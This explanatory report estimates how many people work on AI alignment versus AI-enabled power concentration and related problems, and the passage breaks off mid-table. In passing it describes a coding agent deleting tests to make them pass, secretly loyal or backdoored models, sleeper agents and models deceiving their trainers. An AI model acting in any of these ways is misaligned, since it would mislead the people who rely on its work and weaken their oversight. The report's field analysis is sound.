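# How many people and how much money go to AI problems other than misalignment: the estimates, their reliability and what they imply

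## What is being counted, and why

Discussions of AI risk often compare some 600 to 1,000 people who work on alignment with the "tens" or "a few dozen" who work on AI-enabled power concentration. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their makers intend, and AI-enabled power concentration is the risk that AI leaves a few people in charge of everyone else. The 600 is the total for technical AI safety in a September 2025 list of organisations and their staff. The 1,000 is the low end of an estimate by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, who spoke of "1000 or 2000 full-time people" in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. The few dozen come from 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to that problem by the researcher Rose Hadshar.

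These figures measure different things. Todd was talking about the loss of human control over AI, the list covers many kinds of technical safety work, and Hadshar's few dozen include people who spend only part of their time on the problem. Dividing one figure by another requires defining the terms first.

### Misalignment and four other areas

An AI system is misaligned when it does not reliably pursue the goals that its users or makers have for it. A small case is a coding agent that is told to make a program pass its tests and does so by deleting the tests. The extreme case is AI takeover, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes as a scenario where a sufficiently advanced AI is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. Technical alignment is research meant to prevent misalignment or limit the damage from it. Published counts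 often include it in a wider category, technical AI safety, which also covers work against deliberate misuse of AI.

The other four areas would remain problems even if every AI system did what its operators told it to do.

Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* describes AI-enabled power concentration as a small group amassing "huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else". One job in this area is to test models for secret loyalties. A secretly loyal model behaves as its users expect while covertly serving one person or a small group. Testers look for hidden agendas and for backdoors, which are inputs that trigger behaviour the model otherwise does not show. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* includes developing such methods among its proposed safeguards. The testing also matters for later models, because models may help build their successors, and a loyalty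 could pass from one generation to the next and end up in systems that governments and armies use.

Better alignment does little against this, since a system that carries out a would-be dictator's orders is aligned with the dictator. It may even make things worse. Hadshar points out that people who doubt whether their AI is aligned will be less willing to attempt a power grab with it, because it might turn on them, and that solving alignment would remove this restraint. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* therefore assumes that operators can more or less get AI to do what they want, and maps how power could still become concentrated.

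AI welfare is work on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and on how people should treat them if they do. Someone working on it might test a model before its release to see whether it states the same preferences when questions are reworded, and whether it avoids certain tasks when it has a free choice. They would also have to consider how much either result reveals about whether the model experiences anything, given that it learned to talk from human text. Others work on policy. *Memo on some neglected topics* suggests drafting proposals for how AI companies could treat digital minds better, then pressing the companies to adopt them. A model could follow every instruction and still have interests, so aligning it doesn't settle whether it has them. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill expects AI systems to get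 at least some rights fairly soon on commercial grounds alone, such as the right to make contracts, and warns that the first legal decisions could set a precedent for how people treat digital beings later.

AI epistemics concerns the effect of AI on people's ability to know what is true and to decide well. An engineer who builds an AI fact-checking tool works on this problem, and part of the job is to check whether the tool's verdicts favour one political party or the company whose model it runs on. MacAskill also mentions tools for forecasting, policy advice and coordination. Hadshar describes how an AI adviser could subtly favour its maker, either because the maker trained it to do so or because nobody thought about how the training would skew it. The second case overlaps with misalignment, but in the first the adviser does what its developer wanted and still leaves its users worse informed.

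Post-AGI governance is work on the institutions, rights and rules that societies will need once artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with people at almost all cognitive tasks, can do most human work. A lawyer who drafts rules for claims on space resources works in this area, since somebody has to decide who owns those resources however obedient the robots that mine them are. MacAskill gives two reasons why the rules matter. A country or company that took the resources of the solar system could become more powerful than the rest of the world combined, and almost all the resources that anyone could ever use lie outside the solar system. The lawyer might argue for a reading of the Outer Space Treaty that clearly outlaws "seizers keepers", where whoever takes resources owns them, or might design an alternative in case the treaty breaks down.

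MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that these areas need people of their own because some challenges will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power or reforms of slow institutions, are feasible only if people start on them beforehand. They reject the common view that everything depends on alignment, since misaligned AI would disempower humanity for good and people could use aligned superintelligence to solve all their other problems. They concede that it could solve some of them. *Alignment is not all you need* adds that once AI generates all the wealth, people have no leverage left to make sure that anyone treats them well.

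The areas overlap, so some people could be counted twice. Audits that look for hidden goals in a model help against both AI takeover and secret loyalties, so the same auditor could be counted under misalignment and under other problems. Hadshar's account of power concentration includes tools for better reasoning and the possibility that one actor claims outer space first, so a fact-checking engineer or a space lawyer could each be counted in two areas. A total for the four areas has to count each person once or split their time between areas.

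### Why count people

Head counts matter here because of a method for choosing between problems. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd recommends problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person can do the most good there. These factors are usually called scale, tractability and neglectedness, where neglectedness means how few resources already go to a problem.

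Resources can be measured in money or in people. Todd compares climate change with pandemics in dollars, with $6–10 billion a year of philanthropic spending on climate change against about $1 billion on preventing pandemics. Resources for risks from advanced AI are usually measured in people, probably partly because some of the funding is private and AI companies seldom publish a budget for each team, whereas an area with a handful of organisations is small enough for somebody inside it to know most of the people. The number of people also has some bearing on tractability. Hadshar writes that so few people have tried anything against AI-enabled power concentration that nobody yet knows what works.

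A head count measures input, so it misses differences in how much people get done. Ten people with access to a leading company's unreleased models may get more done than fifty people without it.

### Headcount, FTE and two kinds of count

Headcount is the number of people who do some work on a problem. FTE, or full-time equivalent, converts their time into full-time jobs. If 36 people work on a problem, 12 of them full time and 24 of them one day in five, the headcount is 36 and the FTE is 12 + (24 × 0.2) = 16.8, less than half the headcount. The 600 for technical AI safety is in FTE, while Hadshar's few dozen for power concentration is a headcount, and she adds that even fewer do the work full time. Comparing the two figures directly makes power concentration look better staffed, relative to technical safety, than it is.

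An organisation count is an estimate made by listing organisations and adding up the relevant staff at each. Its main advantage is that readers can dispute individual entries. It errs in both directions, missing academics who do relevant work outside organisations labelled as part of the field and including people at those organisations who work on something else.

An insider count is an estimate of how many people someone in the field knows of. Hadshar's estimate is one. Todd gave another when a reader asked him how many people work on each AI risk. He was confident, "from knowing the orgs in the field", that thousands rather than tens of thousands work on misalignment. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, a person with a strong record of prediction, but had not published them. An insider count may well include independent researchers whom no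 list would catch, but outsiders cannot check it, and it is limited to people the insider knows of. For a new area whose people are scattered over several disciplines and countries, it is arguably best read as a minimum.

### Narrow and broad scope

The choice of scope can change a figure more than any of this. A narrow scope includes only people who work explicitly on the extreme, advanced-AI version of a problem, while a broad scope adds those whose ordinary work bears on it. Hadshar draws this distinction for power concentration: many people in governments, the legal system, universities and civil society work against concentrated power in general, but very few work on the AI-driven version. A broad count would include antitrust lawyers, whom a narrow count would leave out, and would presumably run to many thousands of people.

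Alignment has the same difficulty. In June 2026 *PSA*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, said that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. Its first title had said that almost nobody works on alignment at all, but the writers changed it because they found it unnecessarily provocative. In the discussion under *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, one commenter objected that research on existing models also counts, and put "direct alignment work" at "a few hundred people". *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from 80,000 Hours, gives a broader estimate of "only a few thousand people", which covers everybody focused on the most important challenges from AI, including power concentration. All three estimates could be correct, because they count different kinds of work.

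Labour-market researchers face the same problem. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), criticises existing measures of the AI workforce for grouping together many roles with different skill requirements, and narrows the definition to AI development jobs before estimating their number. A comparison between two problems likewise needs to define both equally narrowly or equally broadly. If a few thousand people are counted as working on AI risks in general and a few dozen on the extreme form of one of them, the gap reflects the difference in scope as much as any difference in neglect.

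### The steps of a count

To see how a count works, suppose somebody wants to know how many people build or test AI tools that help the public check claims.

That sentence sets the scope, which excludes, for example, newspaper fact-checkers who use no AI. The next step is to list the organisations where people within that scope work. Here there are three: a start-up that makes a fact-checking tool, a university centre for technology and society, and a policy team at an AI company.

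The next decision is what share of each organisation's staff to count, which takes the most judgement. The September 2025 list counted 25 FTE at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, in its section on non-technical work. A researcher at the centre replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically relevant to the governance of transformative AI, which would reduce the entry to about six. There also has to be a rule for support staff. Todd told Qureshi (2026), in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that many organisations name operations (such as management, hiring and accounting) as their biggest shortage of talent, so a count of researchers alone leaves out people the organisations consider essential. A count can include or exclude support staff, as long as it does the same for every entry.

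After that the counter converts people to FTE, adds up the column, and puts a low and a high value on each uncertain entry.

| Organisation | All staff | People in scope | Share of their time | FTE | Low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 10 | 8 | all | 8 | 8 |
| University centre | 24 | 6 | half | 3 | 1.5 to 6 |
| Policy team | 40 | 4 | a quarter | 1 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Total | 74 | 18 | | 12 | 10 to 16 |

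The range here assumes that 3 to 12 people at the centre and 2 to 8 on the policy team are in scope. The same three organisations yield 74, 18 or 12, depending on whether the counter reports all staff, headcount or FTE. The range of 10 to 16 covers only uncertainty about the shares. If the list is missing a fourth organisation, the true figure is higher than the table allows for, and the counter can only add a margin by judgement and state its size.

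## Counting the people who work on technical alignment

Nobody publishes a regular count of the people who work on technical alignment. The closest thing is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), the source of the figure of 600. It has one table for technical AI safety and another for policy, governance and advocacy. In the first version, 70 technical organisations had a total of 620 active FTE and 45 non-technical organisations had 489. Writers who put the whole field at 1,100 people are adding the two totals and rounding.

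### How McAleese made the list

McAleese found the organisations with Gemini Deep Research, Google's web research tool, and with data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. He then visited the organisations' websites and estimated the staff himself. He told a reader that he had looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's publications, and that the final figure was "an intuitive guess". For the big AI companies, he worked from research agendas and papers, and counted only the teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

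The result is a single figure for each organisation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has the largest, at 50. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do by themselves, has 31, and MATS has 20. Most of the rest are university groups and small non-profits with fewer than ten people, and a few are one person.

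The list also gives the year each organisation started, so McAleese could draw curves back to 2010. Exponential curves fitted the technical side best, with organisations growing 24% a year and FTE 21% a year. The 21% is probably too low, because his curve gives every organisation its present staff from its first year, which overstates the early numbers and makes growth look slower. For example, Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers already appear in 2010, when the company was new. A reader who had been in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research, where the curve had about 50, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

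### Errors in the table

The technical rows of the first version add up to 649, not the printed total of 645. Three of the organisations, with 25 FTE between them, had closed by 2025, so the active total should have been 624, not 620.

A larger error is that the table lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. A reader asked whether one row was for the core team and the other for volunteers at its hackathons. McAleese replied that it was a mistake, and in the LessWrong copy he replaced both rows with one of 30. The technical rows in that copy add up to 629, or 604 without the closed organisations, and its text gives the same totals. However, the line under the table still gives 645, and the text still gives 70 organisations although the table now has 69 rows. The non-technical rows do add up to 489. The corrected text raises the non-technical count to 49 organisations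 and 500 FTE, but the four additions are missing from the table.

These errors hardly matter to users of the list, because they change the active total by 16 people, less than 3%, and don't affect McAleese's rounded figure of 600.

A row can also be out of date, and adding up the rows won't show this. The list gives 15 FTE for the group of David Krueger, an AI researcher, at Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report that grades AI companies on safety, describes him as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal. Whoever updates the list has to find out whether his group moved with him, shrank or dissolved.

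### How much of the 604 is work on misalignment

When a reader asked McAleese whether his list covered only misalignment or any potentially catastrophic risk from AI, he answered that the technical organisations work on many things. He said the largest group does empirical research on language models, including alignment, robustness and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse. Research on jailbreaks mostly protects against malicious users, and it would be needed even if models had no goals of their own. The list therefore has fewer than 604 people who work on misalignment.

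To see by how much, one can sort the rows by kind of organisation and ask what share of each kind's work concerns misalignment.

Six entries, totalling 88 FTE, are training programmes, shared offices or student groups: Apart Research, MATS, the Constellation and LISA research centres, the fellowship programme PIBBSS and a student team at Harvard. Their staff mostly support other people's research, so whether they count depends on the rule for support staff.

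McAleese himself labels five entries, with 21 FTE, as AI security. Some of them sell protection against attacks on AI systems. Epoch AI has 5 FTE for forecasting. Formation Research has 2 for "lock-in risk", the danger that some set of values or some regime becomes permanent. Its row belongs in the count for problems other than misalignment, since lock-in concerns people who work on power concentration and post-AGI governance.

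The university groups are harder to judge. A professor's group of ten may have two doctoral students working on alignment and eight on making models more reliable in general. The UK AI Security Institute studies both loss of control and misuse, such as cyberattacks. Goodfire (29 FTE), one of the independent organisations, is an interpretability company with customers, and its research could serve alignment, debugging or both.

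| Kind of organisation | FTE in the list | Share on misalignment | FTE on misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 90 | two thirds to all | 60 to 90 |
| Government bodies | 51 | a third to two thirds | 17 to 34 |
| Training programmes, shared offices, student groups | 88 | none to three quarters | 0 to 66 |
| AI security | 21 | none to a third | 0 to 7 |
| University groups | 125 | a quarter to three quarters | 31 to 94 |
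| Forecasting and lock-in | 7 | none | 0 |
| Independent research organisations and start-ups | 222 | two thirds to all | 148 to 222 |
| Total | 604 | | 256 to 513 |

The shares are judgements, and a reader who knows an organisation better can replace them. They put between about 250 and 500 of the 604 FTE on misalignment. The low end excludes all support staff and counts only a small share of academic work, while the high end counts larger shares of both. The range is consistent with the "few hundred people" that the LessWrong commenter suggested for direct alignment work.

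### People the list leaves out

The range above covers only people at organisations that McAleese found. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) objected that McAleese had counted the staff of AI safety organisations rather than the people working on AI safety. The researcher expected the academics missing from such a list to outnumber the employees it wrongly includes.

McAleese agreed. He said the list would leave out, for example, someone who thinks of themselves as a language-model researcher and splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. He said he might add a category for such people. The CHAI researcher answered that some of the missing academics work on safety more or less full time, so part-timers explain only some of the gap.

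The same researcher had checked the list's figure for CHAI itself, which was 10 FTE, and found that the true number of technical FTE was about 18. If McAleese had underestimated every university group by the same proportion, their total would be 225 FTE instead of 125. One correction is not enough to establish this, because people have little reason to write in when the figure for their organisation is right. It does show that an estimate from a website can be far off, even for a well-known centre.

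Chinese groups are another gap in the technical table, which lists only one, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTE. The CHAI researcher wrote that many were missing, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. The researcher also mentioned "responsible AI" programmes at American universities, which may or may not qualify. McAleese asked readers to send him whatever he had missed.

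Some people objected that entries were too high. When a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre said this about the centre's entry, McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant fraction for each non-technical organisation and might have guessed too high, and he offered to reduce the entry. The researcher expected the same problem at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has 15 FTE in the list. Corrections of this kind would lower the 489 but not change the technical total.

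A LessWrong reader used McAleese's own revisions to estimate how many researchers his count misses. His 2022 count implied that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2025 list implied more than 100. To the reader, McAleese seemed to keep discovering people who had been in the field for years. If that continued, the true 2025 total was probably 50% to 100% higher than his count, or roughly 900 to 1,200. McAleese agreed that this was part of the explanation, since the new list includes more organisations. But he had also changed his model. In the old one, each organisation grew steadily from one person, while in the new one it has today's staff from the start, which raises the 2016 figures without any new discovery. The revisions are therefore weak evidence for an undercount of that size.

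### Safety teams at the AI companies

The entries for the AI companies are probably the least accurate, and they matter most, because these companies have grown quickly. A reader complained that the list treated them unevenly. In the non-technical table, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have 10 FTE each and Anthropic has none. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears in neither table. McAleese promised to add more companies. Another reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed. A third was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. McAleese conceded that he might be underestimating both, and that his method misses staff who work on safety only some of the time.

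Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) provides a rough check on McAleese's counts. This yearly survey of research directions, drawn from public papers and posts, lists each big company's safety teams and some of their members. For Google DeepMind it names 29 people, almost as many as the 30 McAleese counts in the whole company, and the list is not meant to be complete. For OpenAI it names 17, two more than McAleese's total, though some of them do not work on safety full time. For Anthropic it names 13 teams, including interpretability, alignment stress-testing, control, safeguards and model welfare. With 40 FTE, each team would have about three people. The model welfare team should not count as alignment, since it works on AI welfare.

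Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, reportedly put it at about 20 people in 2023. OpenAI later closed the team. Arb Research found no named successor, but it did find an alignment team and several safety systems teams. A total of 15 for all these teams in 2025 looks low.

The review also estimates safety staff as a share of all employees at five large companies, from under 1% at the lowest to under 5% at the highest. These are upper limits, and converting them into numbers of staff requires each company's headcount. A company with 4,000 employees and an estimate of under 5% could have almost 200 safety staff, several times McAleese's estimate for any company, or it could have 50.

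The count depends heavily on whether it includes post-training, the stage at which a company takes a model that can only continue text and trains it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and behave consistently. Arb Research calls this approach iterative alignment and puts it at more than 500 FTE "in some sense", nearly as many as on McAleese's whole technical list. These engineers make models act as intended, which is the definition of alignment, but any company would do the same work to have a product it can sell. Arb Research says the hope behind the approach rests on a series of assumptions, for example that things will generally go smoothly as models become more capable, and that models will not learn to deceive their trainers without practice. Someone who accepts these assumptions would include post-training staff and count more than 1,000 people, while someone who worries mainly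 about AI takeover would probably leave most of them out.

Adding up the review's estimates for every research direction would count some researchers two or three times because, according to its *Methodology*, people and work can appear under several directions at once. The review's scope is narrower than McAleese's in one respect, since it leaves out misuse, policy and AI rights. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

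The most recent evidence on company teams comes from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, which covers the period up to 3 June. The institute reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A few months earlier, Arb Research had listed two teams there, for applied safety and model evaluation, nominally focused on misuse. Leaving xAI out of a count of alignment staff therefore makes little difference to the total. The institute's survey of companies includes nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai responded, which makes the survey a better starting point for a new count than LinkedIn.

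The scope of the count is also unclear for government institutes. McAleese counts 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTE at the UK AI Security Institute, and 50 FTE at the European AI Office, all non-technical. The European AI Office enforces the EU's rules on AI, and only part of that work concerns loss of control.

### The counts of 2022 and 2023

McAleese's first count, in 2022, came to about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTE. The technical count doubled to 600 by 2025, which is growth of 26% a year, a little faster than his fitted curve. However, the two counts differ in method. In 2022 he defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and excluded nearer problems such as bias or self-driving cars. The 2025 list includes AI security start-ups and institutes that work largely on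 present harms. The 2022 count also had a category of about 80 independent researchers, scattered academics and participants in training programmes, which the 2025 list lacks.

Unlike the later count, the earlier one gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for most organisations, with a note on his confidence. He first gave the Leverhulme Centre a middle estimate of 10 and a high one of 70. After a reader questioned this, he reduced the middle estimate to 5 and then to 4. The 2025 count lists the same centre at 25 FTE. Part of the apparent growth on the non-technical side therefore comes from his counting more generously.

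McAleese also found a separate sign that the non-technical field grew. In 2022 he found 45 researchers who listed "AI governance" as a label on their Google Scholar profiles, and by 2025 there were more than 300. Only about 8 of the 45 worked outside the organisations he had already listed. If the same proportion held in 2025, his list would be missing about 50 of the 300. Adding a label takes little effort, though, so the number of labels may have grown faster than the work.

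Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated the total for 80,000 Hours at 400 FTE, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them worked on technical safety. The estimate replaced an earlier one of 300, and Hilton stressed that the increase reflected a better estimate and not new arrivals. It combined three methods:

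| Method | Technical FTE, mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTE, mean (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a public database of organisations and people | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| Gavin Leech's figures, which include academics | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese's 2022 count, slightly rearranged | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

Hilton then took the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. A single high value raises the geometric mean less than it raises an ordinary average. For technical work, the cube root of 196 × 580 × 267 is about 312, and for governance, the cube root of 151 × 100 × 81 is about 107. The total is 419, which rounds to 400.

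The three methods draw on many of the same organisations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Hilton spent about two days on the work and called the estimate very uncertain. The estimate for support staff is even less certain. Hilton applied a ratio of staff to researchers from the database and got about 800 people in complementary roles, with an interval of 2 to 2,357.

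The figure of 400 is still quoted, but it describes the field as it was around the end of 2022. Qureshi (2025), in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, reports that a new profile has replaced the 2022 article in which the figure appeared.

### Leech's argument about academia

Unlike the other rows, Hilton's second row includes academics outside the labelled field. Including them goes back to an argument Gavin Leech made in 2020. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had been saying that hardly anyone worked on AI safety. Leech replied that they were counting only their own organisations, and that ordinary academic research made a contribution of at least the same order of magnitude.

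The argument has three steps. Some research meant to make AI more capable also makes current systems safer. Robustness is an example, because a system that noise can easily break is both unsafe and not very useful. Some of the research on making current systems safer will also help to align much more advanced ones. And academia is so large that even a small overlap amounts to many people. Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000, and wrote the relevant share of their work as

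relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where C is the share of AI research that goes to capabilities, S the share that goes to short-term safety, CS the part of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL the part of short-term safety that overlaps with long-term safety.

To illustrate the formula with invented values, suppose there are 90,000 academics and C is 90%, S 2%, CS 5% and SL 10%. The relevant share is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0065, or 585 people. Leech assumed that a unit of such work is 80% less effective than a unit of explicit work on advanced AI, which makes the 585 people the equivalent of 117. Reducing SL to 2% lowers the result to 23. The result is proportional to SL because SL multiplies both terms, and SL is also the quantity on which researchers disagree most. If techniques that work on current models don't carry over to much more capable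 ones, SL is close to zero and so is the academic contribution. Leech acknowledged this and warned readers not to trust the model's average outputs.

One researcher who replied gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right, but thought it more likely that the discount should be larger than 80%, because alignment probably needs focused attention and people trying to do something else rarely solve its core problems by accident. The researcher guessed that the labelled field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. Leech granted that weighting by value would be better than using headcounts, which he had chosen because they were easier to get.

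Todd pointed out that almost every problem benefits from work that people do for other reasons, so this spillover makes AI safety look less neglected than other problems only if AI safety receives more of it. Antitrust lawyers' work helps with power concentration, for example, just as robustness research helps with alignment.

The boundary of the field has also moved since Leech wrote. His main example of relevant academic work outside the labelled field was the Stanford Center for AI Safety, whose description did not mention advanced AI or alignment. McAleese's 2025 list includes that centre with 20 FTE, as many as MATS. The list now covers some of the academic work that Leech accused others of ignoring, so the two McAleese counts and Leech's estimate are closer than they seem.

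### "A few thousand" and the situation in 2026

80,000 Hours says McAleese's figure of 1,100 may be an undercount, for the same reason the researcher at CHAI gives. It also describes the 1,100 as people working on existential risks from AI, which is narrower than McAleese's own description, since his list includes work on misuse and ordinary security. It gives no list, breakdown or range for its own estimate of a few thousand people.

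To show how small even that number is, 80,000 Hours compares it with the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000. These comparisons make AI work look somewhat more neglected than a like-for-like count would, because they compare people who focus on a problem with an organization's entire staff, including accountants and park rangers.

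The estimate of a few thousand also covers other risks from AI, so it cannot be used for alignment alone. Todd's "1000 or 2000", for loss of control, is closer, but still two to eight times the 250 to 500 FTE that a strict reading of McAleese's list yields. Growth explains a small part of the difference. At 21% a year, the September 2025 count of 604 would have grown to about 770 by December 2026, and the strict range to between 325 and 650. The rest would have to come from larger company teams, academics who do not use the label, and a broader scope. It is plausible, given the evidence on the companies, that they add a few hundred. Whether academics add another few hundred depends on Leech's SL.

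Growth may have been faster than that. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Growth of 21% on a base of 604 means fewer than 130 new people a year. If one fellow in four took a full-time job in the field, the fellowships alone would add about 500. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but it is unusually selective, and many other programmes are short or remote. Some fellows will also return to their degrees or go into policy. Unless most of the 2026 fellows leave, a list based on the field in September 2025 will soon be much too small, for governance organisations as well as technical ones.

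## Counting the people who work on AI-enabled power concentration

Nobody has published a list like McAleese's for AI-enabled power concentration. The main estimate is one sentence in the profile Rose Hadshar wrote for 80,000 Hours. It says the organisation is aware of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" who work on reducing the risk, and even fewer who do so full time. 80,000 Hours released the audio version on its *Narrations* podcast feed on 12 December 2025, so the estimate is about a year old.

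Hadshar made this count as an insider. She is a researcher at Forethought, an Oxford non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. In 2025 she wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper on how a small group could use AI to seize a government, with her colleague Tom Davidson and with Lukas Finnveden. An earlier 80,000 Hours article on power grabs draws largely on that paper. In *New 80k problem profile*, her post announcing the newer article, she thanks nine people, including Davidson, for comments and other help. She probably knows most of the people who work on the problem under that name, but she is less likely to have heard of a small team in a defence ministry or a group that publishes in Chinese.

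The profile gives neither a range nor a list of the people counted, and "a few dozen" could mean 25 or 60. The closest it comes is a footnote naming six organisations that have worked on the problem before or that 80,000 Hours knows to be interested in it: Forethought, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. An organisation can be interested in the problem without having anyone working on it. The footnote also mentions the researchers behind two other ideas, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse, who work elsewhere.

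### Other statements about the number

Benjamin Todd writes that "only tens of people" focus directly on the problem. The statement appears both in a chapter of his career guide, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, and on his own blog, so it counts as one estimate. Its footnote leads to a table of historical economic data by Angus Maddison that belongs to a graph elsewhere in the chapter, which leaves the estimate with no relevant source. Todd's figure of about 1,000 for alignment does have a source, McAleese's list. The current chapter cites web pages archived in January 2026, a month after Hadshar's profile came out, and Todd co-founded the organisation that published the profile. His "tens" therefore probably restates her "few dozen".

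A member of EuroSafeAI published the LessWrong map of research directions on power concentration in 2026. The writer thought that Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI did most of the work, and guessed that perhaps a dozen people work on the problem full time. The guess is useful because Hadshar gives no number for full-time staff, but it isn't independent of her estimate, since the writer had read her profile and recommends it. The two lists of organisations share only Forethought, so the writer did not simply copy Hadshar's footnote, and neither list is complete.

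Two further remarks are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Stead and Hobbs say in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) that relatively few organisations work on these risks, but they were new to the area and thank Hadshar for feedback. In a comment under Hadshar's announcement, a staff member of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, hoped that ten times as many people would be usefully working on the risk in 2027, and expected "rough going for the first 50 people". If 50 was the number hoped for in 2027, the commenter thought that only about five people were doing useful work in late 2025. This may read too much into a blog comment, but a grant-maker sees who applies for money, and this one evidently did not see many people working on the risk.

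### A count from organisations

The organisations in these two lists are a place to start, and Forethought is the best documented of them. Its *About us* page, in a copy from November 2026, lists 14 staff, nine in research posts and five in leadership or operations. Most of them work on other subjects, and even Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, the two most associated with power concentration, divide their time. The *Tom Davidson* page has seven publications between May 2025 and March 2026. Two bear directly on power concentration. One is about whether a single country could outgrow the rest of the world, and the other sets out research on preventing data poisoning, a way of planting hidden behaviour in a model through its training data. The other five are on subjects such as the character of AI systems and the speed of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI. Hadshar's record is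 similar. Of the four articles from spring 2025 on the *Rose Hadshar* page, one is the paper on coups, and she wrote the 80,000 Hours profile later that year. Publications are a crude measure of time, but these make it more plausible that the two spend a third to a half of their time on power concentration than all of it. The low estimate for Forethought is three people (Davidson, Hadshar and somebody to deal with newcomers to the area), and the high one is half the staff.

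Formation Research is much smaller. Its founder, Alfie Lamerton, works on AI-enabled totalitarianism, coups and extreme power concentration, according to MATS's *Alfie Lamerton*. His 2024 Manifund proposal, *Minimising Lock-In Risk*, requested funding for him to run the project for a year and perhaps hire one researcher in the second half. In *Here Are The Pathways* (Lamerton, 2026), he was looking for a cofounder, a machine-learning researcher and a security researcher. Formation Research therefore has at least one person, and would have four if he filled every post. McAleese's figure of 2 FTE is between the two.

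EuroSafeAI has several members, but any figure for how many work on power concentration is a guess, and so is any figure for the five remaining organisations in Hadshar's footnote. One to three people at each, spending a small part of their time on it, seems reasonable, because Hadshar lists these organisations only for past research or present interest.

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, as AI systems take over the work, without anyone seizing power. Lamerton names one main group working on it, Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) at Charles University in Prague, and says it is the only pre-existing group that studies AI systems in terms of this threat. The topic is one of several main interests at ACS, which also studies what Lamerton calls AI sociology, the behaviour that emerges when many AI agents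 act within a complex system. Individuals outside ACS also work on gradual disempowerment, such as David Duvenaud, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed about the idea, and Raymond Douglas, who wrote a list of research projects on it. The low estimate of three people consists of Duvenaud, Douglas and Jan Kulveit, the first author of the main paper.

It's debatable whether researchers on gradual disempowerment belong in this count. Hadshar explains in a footnote that gradual disempowerment overlaps heavily with power concentration but includes cases where AI systems end up with the power and no human has any, which her definition of power concentration excludes. Their research could therefore go under misalignment or post-AGI governance instead. They are included because 80,000 Hours treats them as people to follow on power concentration, but only for a share of their time, to allow for their work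 on other problems.

The intelligence curse is an economic argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine that states funded by oil tend to treat their citizens worse than states funded by income tax, because they need their citizens less, and that AI revenue could have the same effect everywhere. Lamerton also mentions Workshop Labs, which builds technology meant to amplify human workers instead of replacing them. The count omits it for the same reason that a strict count of alignment omits most product engineers.

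No AI company publishes how many of its staff work on this problem. Some do relevant research, such as Anthropic's work on sleeper agents, which are models that keep a hidden behaviour through safety training. But audits for secret loyalties also serve alignment, and the people who do them already appear in the alignment figures, so this count includes no company staff.

| Group | People in scope | Share of their time | FTE |
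|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 3 to 7 | a third to a half | 1 to 3.5 |
| Formation Research | 1 to 4 | all | 1 to 4 |
| EuroSafeAI | 2 to 6 | a quarter to a half | 0.5 to 3 |
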